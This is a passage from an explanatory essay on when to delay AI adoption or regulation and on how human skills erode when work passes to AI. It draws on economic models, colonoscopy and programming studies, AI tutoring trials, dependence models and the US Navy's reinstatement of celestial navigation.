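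Damage also continues after the evidence arrives, until the remedy takes full effect. Suppose the evidence arrives after five years, and people then need another five to bring the yearly gain steadily down to zero. The stock gains 20 units in the first five years and 10 more in the next five. D is then 30, the average loss from waiting is 12, and acting now is better. Someone who correctly judges how much the stock grows before the evidence arrives could still make the wrong choice by assuming that it stops growing that day.

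Waiting is harder to justify when the evidence might not arrive in time. Suppose D is 15, but people who miss the warning suffer damage of 100. If they are certain to notice it, the average loss from waiting is 7.5. Once the chance of missing it exceeds about 11%, acting now has the lower average loss. The safety of a wait, long or short, can therefore depend on whether there is a reliable early signal.

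### Economic models of adopting AI

For a government, waiting on AI can mean delaying adoption, which resembles preserving the land. It can also mean allowing adoption but delaying regulation, which resembles continuing to emit.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but also do damage through misuse. In the model, society can learn about the risks over time, and the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal. Although a more productive technology is worth more, it can also do more damage, so there is more reason to learn about the risk first.

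Companies won't choose to wait on their own if they bear only part of the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a single rule for all industries would help but generally wouldn't be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the suggested remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular industries. It adds that the order matters because switching back is easier before many industries depend on the technology. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks in the best way for society.

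Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, they learn nothing by waiting. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

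This disagreement goes back to an assumption in the original theory. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Without that assumption, an owner could preserve the land forever and never learn what development would do. The same problem arises in climate economics. Pindyck describes a model by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad in which the ability to learn can justify higher emissions now, because a larger stock of greenhouse gases reveals more about the damage.

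Whether to wait therefore depends on whether learning requires adoption and whether people can undo it. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering an AI tool that gains each user 1 a year. There is a 30% probability that it proves harmful after a year, in which case every hospital that used it must pay to undo the damage. These are the average results for the first year:

| Hospitals using the tool | Undoing costs 1 each | Undoing costs 10 each |
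|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +70 | −200 |
| 5 | +3.5 | −10 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If adoption is easy to undo, all the hospitals should adopt the tool immediately, however they learn about its effects. If adoption is hard to undo and they will learn about the effects without using the tool, perhaps from abroad, they should all wait. If adoption is hard to undo and only use reveals the harm, a trial in five hospitals is best. The trial loses 10 on average, but it lets the hospitals adopt the tool only if it is safe, which is worth 70 a year on average, compared with zero if they never try it.

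Gans seems to accept much of this. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he says AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman's slow start could serve a similar purpose if early users reported what they found. The two models give opposite advice mainly when learning requires widespread use. The answer may therefore differ from one harm to another. Developers can test for some dangers before release, but a school system may have to use a tutoring tool for years to learn its effects.

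Gans has also found that making companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability suits harms that appear soon and have an identifiable cause. It works less well when damage builds up slowly across many organisations, because money may not be able to restore what they lost by the time anyone sues. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to regulate AI now, before they know which rules they will need. In the earlier example, that capacity would shorten the five years between the evidence and the remedy.

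A small trial helps only if the harm would show up in it. A trial in five hospitals can't show what happens to the supply of trained staff when every hospital changes how it recruits. A one-year trial may also miss a harm that accumulates. If staff slowly lose the ability to work without the tool, the first year's results could still be excellent, and other hospitals would reasonably adopt it. Evidence of harm would then appear only after adoption was widespread and hard to reverse. Hospitals could get earlier evidence by regularly testing how well their staff work without the tool, instead of waiting for it to fail.

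## How human skill falls when work passes to AI

The hospital staff who slowly lose the ability to work without a tool are drawing down a stock of skill. Practice and training add to this stock. Disuse reduces it, as does retirement across a whole workforce. People who hand more of their work to AI practise less, so they build less skill and lose more of what they have.

Reliance on AI is the share of a task that people hand to AI. The simplest equation that connects it to skill is:

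dS/dt = r(1 − x − S)

S is mean skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (fully practised). x is reliance on AI, also from 0 to 1, and r is the speed at which skill adjusts. The equation comes from Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, which is mainly about how people choose whether to use AI.

The equation is a mass balance that subtracts the outflow of skill from the inflow. People gain skill from unaided work in proportion to what they still have to learn, so the inflow is r(1 − x)(1 − S). They lose skill when they work with AI, in proportion to the skill they have, so the outflow is rxS. Skill holds steady when S equals 1 − x, so a group that hands 30% of its work to AI ends up with a mean skill of 0.70.

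Lambiotte defines x as the share of people who rely on AI. The result is the same if everyone uses AI for that share of their own work, but the same mean skill can describe very different groups. A mean of 0.40 could come from ten mediocre people, or from four experts and six people who can no longer do the job alone.

### When AI use stops growing

Suppose r is 0.2 a year, an illustrative value that doesn't come from data. Everyone starts fully skilled and without AI. AI's share of the work rises by ten percentage points a year for six years, then stays at 60%.

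| Year | AI's share | Skill | Skill is falling by, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 6 (freeze) | 60% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Eventually | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |

Skill falls fastest at the moment AI use stops growing. It falls at r times the gap between its present level and the level it is heading for. While AI use grows, that level drops by 0.10 a year and skill drops more slowly, so the gap widens. The gap is widest when growth stops, with skill at 0.75 and heading for 0.40, and then halves about every three and a half years.

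When AI's share of the work is frozen at 60%, skill has fallen by 0.25 and has another 0.35 to fall, so more than half of the decline comes after AI use has levelled off. Keeping skill at 0.75 would require cutting AI's share from 60% to 25% immediately.

When skill declines more slowly, more of the loss comes after the freeze. If r were 1 a year, skill would be down to 0.50 at the freeze, with 0.10 still to lose. If r were 0.05, skill would still lose 0.52 over the decades after the freeze, although its level of 0.92 at the freeze would look harmless.

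### How this differs from carbon

If AI use stays constant, skill settles at a stable level. As skill falls, people have less to forget and more to regain from the practice they still get, so the outflow shrinks and the inflow grows until they match. In the example, skill has an outflow of 0.09 a year and an inflow of 0.02 at the freeze, and both are 0.048 once skill reaches 0.40. Constant emissions above uptake keep raising the level of CO2 in the air instead of letting it settle, because part of every tonne stays there more or less permanently.

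Someone who used the correlation heuristic would therefore make a smaller error about skill than about carbon. They would expect skill to level off when AI use does, and it does level off eventually. But they would probably underestimate how much further it falls first, taking 0.75 as the result of handing over 60% of the work when the eventual result is 0.40.

The exact level at which skill settles depends on the assumption that people learn and forget at the same speed, which Lambiotte relaxes later in the paper. If everyone hands over 60% of their work and forgets half as fast as they learn, skill settles at 0.57. If they forget twice as fast as they learn, it settles at 0.25. In the equation, people also get no practice from work done with AI, which is too pessimistic for some ways of using it.

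### How fast unused skills fade

The best general evidence on r is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who didn't use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training in about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two.

If the loss is roughly exponential, these half-lives mean r is between 0.6 and 1.3 a year, three to six times the illustrative value. In the frozen-use example, skill would then be about 0.5 when AI use stopped growing, and would fall by only another 0.08 to 0.15. Most of the harm would come before the freeze, and the fall after it would be less surprising.

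But these rates may be wrong for the work that AI takes over. The meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, while most tasks people hand to AI are mental, and earlier research suggested that mental skills fade faster. On the other hand, the half-lives describe gains from training, and a skill that someone has used daily for twenty years may last much longer.

Skills also fade at quite different rates. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimates that beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope still had 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in quality ratings after a year. The figure for errors is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 to 92%. The three estimates correspond to an r of about 0.3 to 0.5, so a value of 0.2 looks slow for a newly learned skill. Nobody has a good figure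 for experienced professionals who hand over part of their work and keep doing the rest.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The most direct evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

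*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences, with an odds ratio of 0.69.

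The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Three months in one country is also a narrow basis for a general claim. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

The detection rate fell by about a fifth, which also seems too fast for ordinary forgetting. Even at the fastest rate in the meta-analysis, doctors who did no colonoscopies at all would have lost less than 15% of their skill on average over three months, and these doctors were still doing hundreds without AI. The margin of error allows for a smaller, slower loss, but if the estimate is about right, a change of habit is a better explanation. Doctors used to software that searches the screen may search it less thoroughly themselves.

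A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
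|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so any effect should have been stronger. They suggest the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when the software was on. A habit like that could form within weeks and disappear as quickly.

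Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors disliked its sound signal, and that experienced doctors may have been less keen on it. People who don't hand over any work have no reason to lose skill, so the trial is weak evidence about doctors who depend on AI. The two studies also measured different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma.

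### Never learning the skill

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from never-skilling, in which someone fails to acquire a skill they should have developed, and from mis-skilling, in which someone learns a flawed version of a skill that looks like the real one.

Never-skilling is harder to notice because the learner's skill never declines. In the equation, an expert and a beginner who both hand 60% of their work to AI end up at 0.40, which is a decline for the expert but an improvement for the beginner. With r at 0.2, the beginner improves every year and reaches 0.25 after five years, so tests at the start and end would show progress. The loss appears only when the beginner is compared with one who worked without AI and would have reached 0.63.

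The less experienced doctors in Norway are an example of the difficulty. An average of 17 months separated their procedures without AI before the trial from those after it, yet they were no better at finding polyps once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have learned most of what they were going to. In another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates did not change after their first 300 colonoscopies. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison group that trained for the same period without AI.

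*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lacked. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the participants were 52 mostly junior software developers, none of whom knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. All of them built two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

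The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They didn't save more time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it.

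| How developers used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it do everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

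The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, as good as the developers who had no AI. The twelve in the top three averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or more able developers may have asked more questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it tested what people had just taken in rather than what they would know a year later.

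The equation can allow for these differences if a share q of the work done with AI counts as practice:

dS/dt = r(1 − x(1 − q) − S)

When q is 0, this is the original equation. If half of the AI-assisted work counted as practice, skill in the frozen-use example would settle at 0.70 instead of 0.40, and if all of it counted, skill wouldn't fall.

Larger experiments also indicate that q is often low. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI help did better while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Giving up sooner could also reduce later practice, though the trials measured only short-term effects.

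*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them request AI help on further puzzles, then tested them again without it. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse on the final test. The lower scores are harder to interpret than a randomised comparison, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask.

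*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the researchers associate with AI use was linked to slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had made the teams for two major contests. The researchers attribute this difference to contests that forbid AI, which select people who use it to support their practice and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same work as long as they have AI.

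### When AI adds to skill

AI can also increase the inflow of skill by teaching. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned.

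Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Google, which makes Gemini, has an interest in the result, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

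Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so a tutor may add more there than in a well-staffed school.

An AI tutor seems to have lowered students' grades at a large American public university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and not significant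 at the usual 5% level.

The tutor may have done harm by displacing other work. Activity in the university's online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a much larger change than in grades. But grades measure skill less directly than a supervised exam does, because they can include credit for coursework and participation. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with the same researcher's study of younger pupils, which found tentative evidence that a little mathematics practice with AI might help struggling pupils.

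A larger trial with a better measure of skill found a gain. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions before giving answers or simulated clients for students to interview. The trial randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. On exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

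Li and colleagues think their result differs from earlier negative ones because instructors designed the tools for their own classes. The Sierra Leone trial partly supports this, since every class used the same product but teachers planned the lessons around it. Neither trial tested this explanation by giving some classes a teacher-designed tool and others a standard one. Li and colleagues also say they had too few classes to tell which designs worked best.

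AI doesn't always seem to need a teacher's involvement to teach well. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. The AI planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems itself.

AI can therefore add to the stock of human skill, as when a tutor withholds the answer so that the student has to practise, or reduce it by supplying finished work that removes the need for practice. In Sierra Leone, only about 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. People at work usually turn to AI for the solution, so the tutoring results probably overstate how much they will learn from it.

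### The missing years

None of these studies follows people long enough to observe the years after AI use stops growing. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, which leaves hardly any room for further growth.

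In the third survey, participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder, but they were still too confident that their answers were right. On the hardest problem, 48% got the right answer, while about 83% believed they had.

That result is about confidence and checking, and it doesn't show that anyone lost skill. Accuracy fell from 95% to 48% between the easiest problem and the hardest, not between the first survey and the last. The study had no comparison group, some of its participants differed from one survey to the next, and confidence was self-reported. Daily use is a poor measure of x, because someone can use AI every day for a small part of their work. If x leveled off when daily use did, the study ended at about the point where skill falls fastest in the equation.

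Companies have plenty of data on how people use AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that these data record people using the skills they already have and show little about whether they are forming new ones. An experienced lawyer and a trainee may send an AI the same request and file the same document, yet learn different things from the work. Controlled experiments can measure what each of them learns, but only for small groups and short periods. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and nobody has the data to show whether it is.

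### Skills that no longer need keeping

Some skills aren't worth keeping, such as working out a square root by hand. Few people need to do it, and little would go wrong if nobody could. Rough mental arithmetic is more useful because it lets people notice when a calculator's answer is ten times too large. People can probably lose a skill safely if they don't need it to catch AI's mistakes or to learn something else, and if they would have time to relearn it should AI become unavailable.

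Anthropic expects that remembering syntax, the exact form each command must take, will matter less in programming. Its researchers gave more weight in their quiz to finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. The developers with AI did worst at finding errors.

Practice doesn't decline equally across a job, so each skill has its own x. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they searched documentation and forums much less, spent less time running code line by line in a debugger, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They said they found and fixed bugs, and solved hard problems independently, about as much as before. Getting worse at searching forums is probably harmless, but losing track of what the code is for is more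 worrying, if these impressions are accurate.

Skill at colonoscopy is worth keeping for now. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients still depended on the doctors' own ability. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor has to look behind each fold. If AI could find nearly every polyp by itself, a drop in unaided detection like the one in Poland would matter mainly when the software failed.

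Tsim and colleagues propose a way to sort tasks in medical training, which they have not yet tested in practice. They would keep AI out of tasks that need ethical, personal or physical judgment, and out of those where a trainee would lose too much by not doing the work. That seems sensible, but they would also let AI take over tasks that the learner knows nothing about and whose results the learner can't check. This is safe only if someone else can check the results.

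Their approach does recognise that a task one person can give up may be essential for another. A senior doctor who has written thousands of patient notes loses little by letting AI write them. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year specialist trainee whose AI-written note was flawless, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

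## What makes a return to unaided work hard

A hospital that finds its trainees can't explain their AI-written notes might tell them to write their own again. Wait-and-see reasoning assumes people can make this kind of change once they see harm. But using AI may make them less willing to go back. As they use it, their skill falls, which makes AI look better by comparison, so they hand over more work and their skill falls further.

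This feedback doesn't always make reliance permanent. Someone whose skill has halved may still go back to unaided work if AI gets worse or more expensive, or if an employer gives them time to practise. Several papers published in 2026 model when people would go back and when they would keep relying on AI.

### Copying successful colleagues

In Lambiotte's model, each person has a skill level between 0 and 1 and works either with AI or without it. Unaided work is worth the person's skill level, so a fully practised expert's work is worth 1. AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it. As in the simpler equation, unaided work builds skill and AI use erodes it, but here the two rates can differ.

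From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person may copy them, and is more likely to if the colleague earns more. For example, an AI user earning 0.6 who sees an expert earning 1 has a 66% chance of switching. The switch may disappoint the AI user, who can copy the expert's way of working but not the expert's skill.

If everyone starts as an expert, the first person to try AI earns b while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1.

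Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left. They go back to unaided work only when b, the advantage of AI, drops below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. This value of b is the threshold of return. If using AI didn't erode people's skill, they would adopt and abandon it at the same threshold, b = 1.

Between the two thresholds, a population can remain all experts or all AI users. At b = 0.6, members of an all-expert population earn 1 each, and members of an all-AI-user population earn 0.6 each. The AI users would all be better off as experts, but they can't become experts by copying one another.

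### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

The threshold of return depends on what happens to the first few people who give up AI. They start with no skill and earn almost nothing. Their skill grows with practice, but each time they compare themselves with an AI user, they may switch back. At b = 0.6, someone with no skill who makes that comparison has a 74% chance of returning to AI.

By Lambiotte's formula, only about 6% of these people keep going long enough to earn as much as an AI user. If they relearn twice as fast, 25% do. Unaided work spreads only if each of them wins over more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. This happens when their skill, averaged over the time they work unaided, is greater than b.

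The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, because people who have relied on AI long enough have no skill left, however fast they lost it. It does affect how easily a population becomes reliant. The table is based on the assumptions that people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and take several weeks to relearn.

| Speed of forgetting | Return if b is below | AI takes over at b = 0.6 if users exceed | Temporary advantage that causes lasting reliance |
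|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of relearning | 0.32 | 71% | 21 weeks |
| Same as relearning | 0.32 | 59% | 16 weeks |
| Twice the speed of relearning | 0.32 | 48% | 13 weeks |

The percentages apply only to populations whose skills have had time to adjust to their use of AI. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. When enough of the skill belonged to people working unaided, everyone eventually gave up AI, and when AI users held most of it, everyone eventually used AI. An unaided worker's skill had about three times as much influence as an AI user's, because colleagues can see its results, while an AI user's skill stays hidden and fades until they return to unaided work.

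The threshold depends on how fast people relearn relative to how often they reconsider. Having people stick with their choice for twice as long would therefore raise the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, as would relearning twice as fast. An employer who wants staff to try working without AI should probably ask them to do it for months rather than days.

### A period of cheap AI

A temporary advantage for AI can leave people relying on it after the advantage ends, because they lose skill in the meantime. Lambiotte starts with few people using AI and b at 0.6, raises b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returns it to 0.6. In this version of the model, people occasionally choose at random, so there is always someone to copy. These random choices also bring the thresholds closer together, to 0.48 and 0.82, but 0.6 still lies between them.

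If the advantage lasts 15 weeks, the population goes back to unaided work in all 20 simulations. At 16 weeks, 30% of the simulated populations keep relying on AI, and from 17 weeks all of them do. The price is then the same as at the start, but most people can no longer earn 0.6 without AI.

Four months is probably too short for real professions. That figure rests on the assumption that an unused skill halves in about three and a half weeks, but the meta-analysis of skills that involve movement found half-lives of 6.5 to 13 months. If skills fade at those speeds and people reconsider every two to four months, to keep the model's proportions the same, the advantage would have to last roughly two and a half to five years. That is still short enough for a long period of low prices to matter.

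Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so 0.32 is not an estimate for doctors or programmers. The exact value also depends on how people choose whom to copy. The gap between the two thresholds is more dependable because it also appears under other copying rules.

Some changes to the assumptions make the gap smaller. If AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, b doesn't have to fall as far before people return. A loss of 0.3 when everyone uses AI raises the threshold for returning from 0.32 to 0.62. The gap also shrinks if skilled people get more out of AI, because losing skill then reduces what people earn with AI as well as without it.

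### Going back together

The people in this model don't plan ahead. They judge unaided work by what a colleague earns today, and nobody can require or pay them to keep at it. A real organisation can do both, so a return might be much easier than the threshold implies.

Suppose b is 0.6 and a firm tells its employees to stop using AI. They start with no skill and relearn at the speeds the meta-analysis found for forgetting. Their work would be worth less than AI-assisted work for about 8 to 18 months, and the firm would recover its losses after roughly two to four years. A firm with enough money and patience could do this even though b is far above the threshold of return, but a firm that needs results this quarter could not, nor could a freelancer whose competitors still use AI.

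The calculation would look worse if people needed some skill in order to learn, as Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume in *The enrichment paradox*. Given the same basic speed of learning, someone starting from nothing takes about 6.6 times as long to regain half of full skill in their model as in Lambiotte's. They therefore describe complete dependence as nearly irreversible. They give no direct evidence that adults who have lost a professional skill relearn it this slowly, and their main remedy is to prevent the loss. In their simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than having no such rule.

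Of the models discussed here, only the one by Park and colleagues was partly fitted to data. They estimated a speed of forgetting for each of four areas, but used only one result per area, which any model with a speed of forgetting could match. For doctors, they used the drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres, which may reflect a change of habit rather than lost skill.

They also fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with internet adoption as a proxy for how much thinking pupils hand over. The fit is close, but many other things changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. The average score across OECD member countries fell only from 500 to 472, so the data don't show anything like the collapse the model predicts.

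That collapse comes when AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. Human skill in the model stays above 0.80 when AI is below 80%, but falls to 0.16 when AI is at 90%. GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023 by Park and colleagues' own measure, which averages exam and coding scores. Either the collapse is slow to arrive or, perhaps more likely, exam scores are a poor guide to how much of a job people will hand over to AI.

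### What other models add

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently built a model much like Lambiotte's. In it, people copy successful colleagues, lose skill when they use AI, and gain less from AI as more people use it. A population can settle into either low use with high skill or high use with low skill, provided the loss of skill outweighs the loss of originality.

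In the first version of the model, everyone who worked unaided had the population's average skill. Both states were then possible whenever AI-assisted work was worth between 0.33 and 0.92 of an expert's work. When each person's skill was tracked separately, and skills adjusted about as fast as people changed their minds, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who keep working unaided stay better than average, so they remain worth copying even when most of their colleagues have lost their skill.

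A return to unaided work is easier when people rarely change how they work than when they change often. But rare changes can also split the population into experts and people who can do little without AI, while frequent changes keep skill more even.

In this model, keeping some practice in AI-assisted work can prevent lasting reliance. By Frigerio and colleagues' formula, the second stable state disappears from the narrower range if people who always use AI keep about half of full skill. In Lambiotte's model, tools that keep users engaged only slow the loss of skill and don't change the threshold of return. The results differ because skill eventually falls to zero in the second case but not in the first, and someone who returns to unaided work with half their skill is worth copying much sooner than someone who returns with none. If part of AI-assisted work counts as practice, as it seemed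 to for the developers who asked the AI questions, skill should stop falling before it reaches zero, which favours the more hopeful result.

Making AI's output more varied gives people less reason to stop using AI, because it makes AI-assisted work more distinctive. In one example, the value at which people return falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while the value at which they adopt AI barely changes.

A person can also become dependent without copying anyone. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a single learner who hands over more work when AI does it better than they do and less when it does worse. If the learner's use of AI were fixed, their skill would settle at one level. Because their use responds to results, they end up either fully skilled and not using AI or unskilled and completely reliant on it, depending on where they start.

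Suppose AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.5, and skill fades twice as readily as it grows. The learner ends up independent if they start by handing over less than a third of the work, and dependent if they start with more. Better AI makes dependence more likely. A learner with a skill of 0.8 can safely hand over at least a third of the work when AI's skill is 0.5, but only 11% when AI's skill is also 0.8.

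The dependent learner does better at first than they would have without AI, and worse later. This result depends on the assumption that, with enough practice, the learner would become better than the AI. That is doubtful for a growing number of tasks, and where it is false, dependence does the learner no harm as long as the AI works. Where it is true, Huang and Vishnoi find that more learners stay independent if they cut back on AI faster when it does worse than they do, or if handing over work carries an extra penalty. They present the model as a guide to what can happen and did not fit it to real learners.

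### When AI rarely fails

People also need skill for the times when AI doesn't work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. When the AI is unavailable or gets something wrong, an engineer has to do the work unaided.

Their model has two periods and a firm whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm decides how much to involve each worker. Involving workers lowers output today, because the AI would have done better, but it builds skill they can use when the AI fails later. The firm plans ahead and correctly predicts how skill changes.

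More reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chance to practise it. In a model by Singh and colleagues, workers learn from a mixture of seeing good AI work and handling failures themselves. With the model's illustrative values, a firm whose AI fails 45% of the time must involve a worker in 57% of the work to keep that worker's skill steady. A firm whose AI fails 5% of the time must involve the worker in 92%. But the second firm has less reason to pay for that involvement, because it will seldom need the worker to step in.

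This depends on how people learn. If workers learned just by watching AI do the job well, the share of unaided work needed to keep their skill steady would stay the same as AI improved, but the firm would still have less reason to pay for it.

The firm's choice may be sensible even though skill declines. If failures are rare and reduce output only from the AI's level to the worker's, keeping everyone in practice could waste more than it saves. But the model contains no disasters, and a firm that expected a rare failure to kill a patient or shut down a power grid would have a stronger reason to keep people in practice.

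The firm's decision may reverse when workers can change jobs. If pay is much the same everywhere, firms can compete for staff by offering work that builds skill, and better AI can then lead them to involve workers more. But they do this mostly for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. When firms don't compete for staff, they involve the least skilled workers most, because those workers have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train as a reserve.

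Employers can also require practice directly. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces that set aside AI-free time, make staff handle a minimum number of cases before giving them access to AI, or have them commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These rules are easier to introduce while experienced people still remember how to do the work.

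### Bringing back celestial navigation

Returning to unaided work is sometimes easy. The Norwegian doctors did not become significantly worse when they gave up their colonoscopy software, perhaps because they had never depended on it. The US Navy's return to celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, is a better test of how hard returning can be, because the Navy had stopped teaching the skill to many new officers.

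The Naval Academy decided in the late 1990s to cut its full class in celestial navigation as outdated, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Students were relieved, since the calculations required an almanac and volumes of tables. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that some lessons continued for a few years and then ended entirely. The U.S. Navy says they ended in 2006 at the Academy and in 2000 in its training programme at other universities.

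The Academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. Its students had received no instruction in it for about nine years, and the class of 2017 was the first to graduate with it again. The Navy also added the subject to its manual of what every officer must know, to make the change last.

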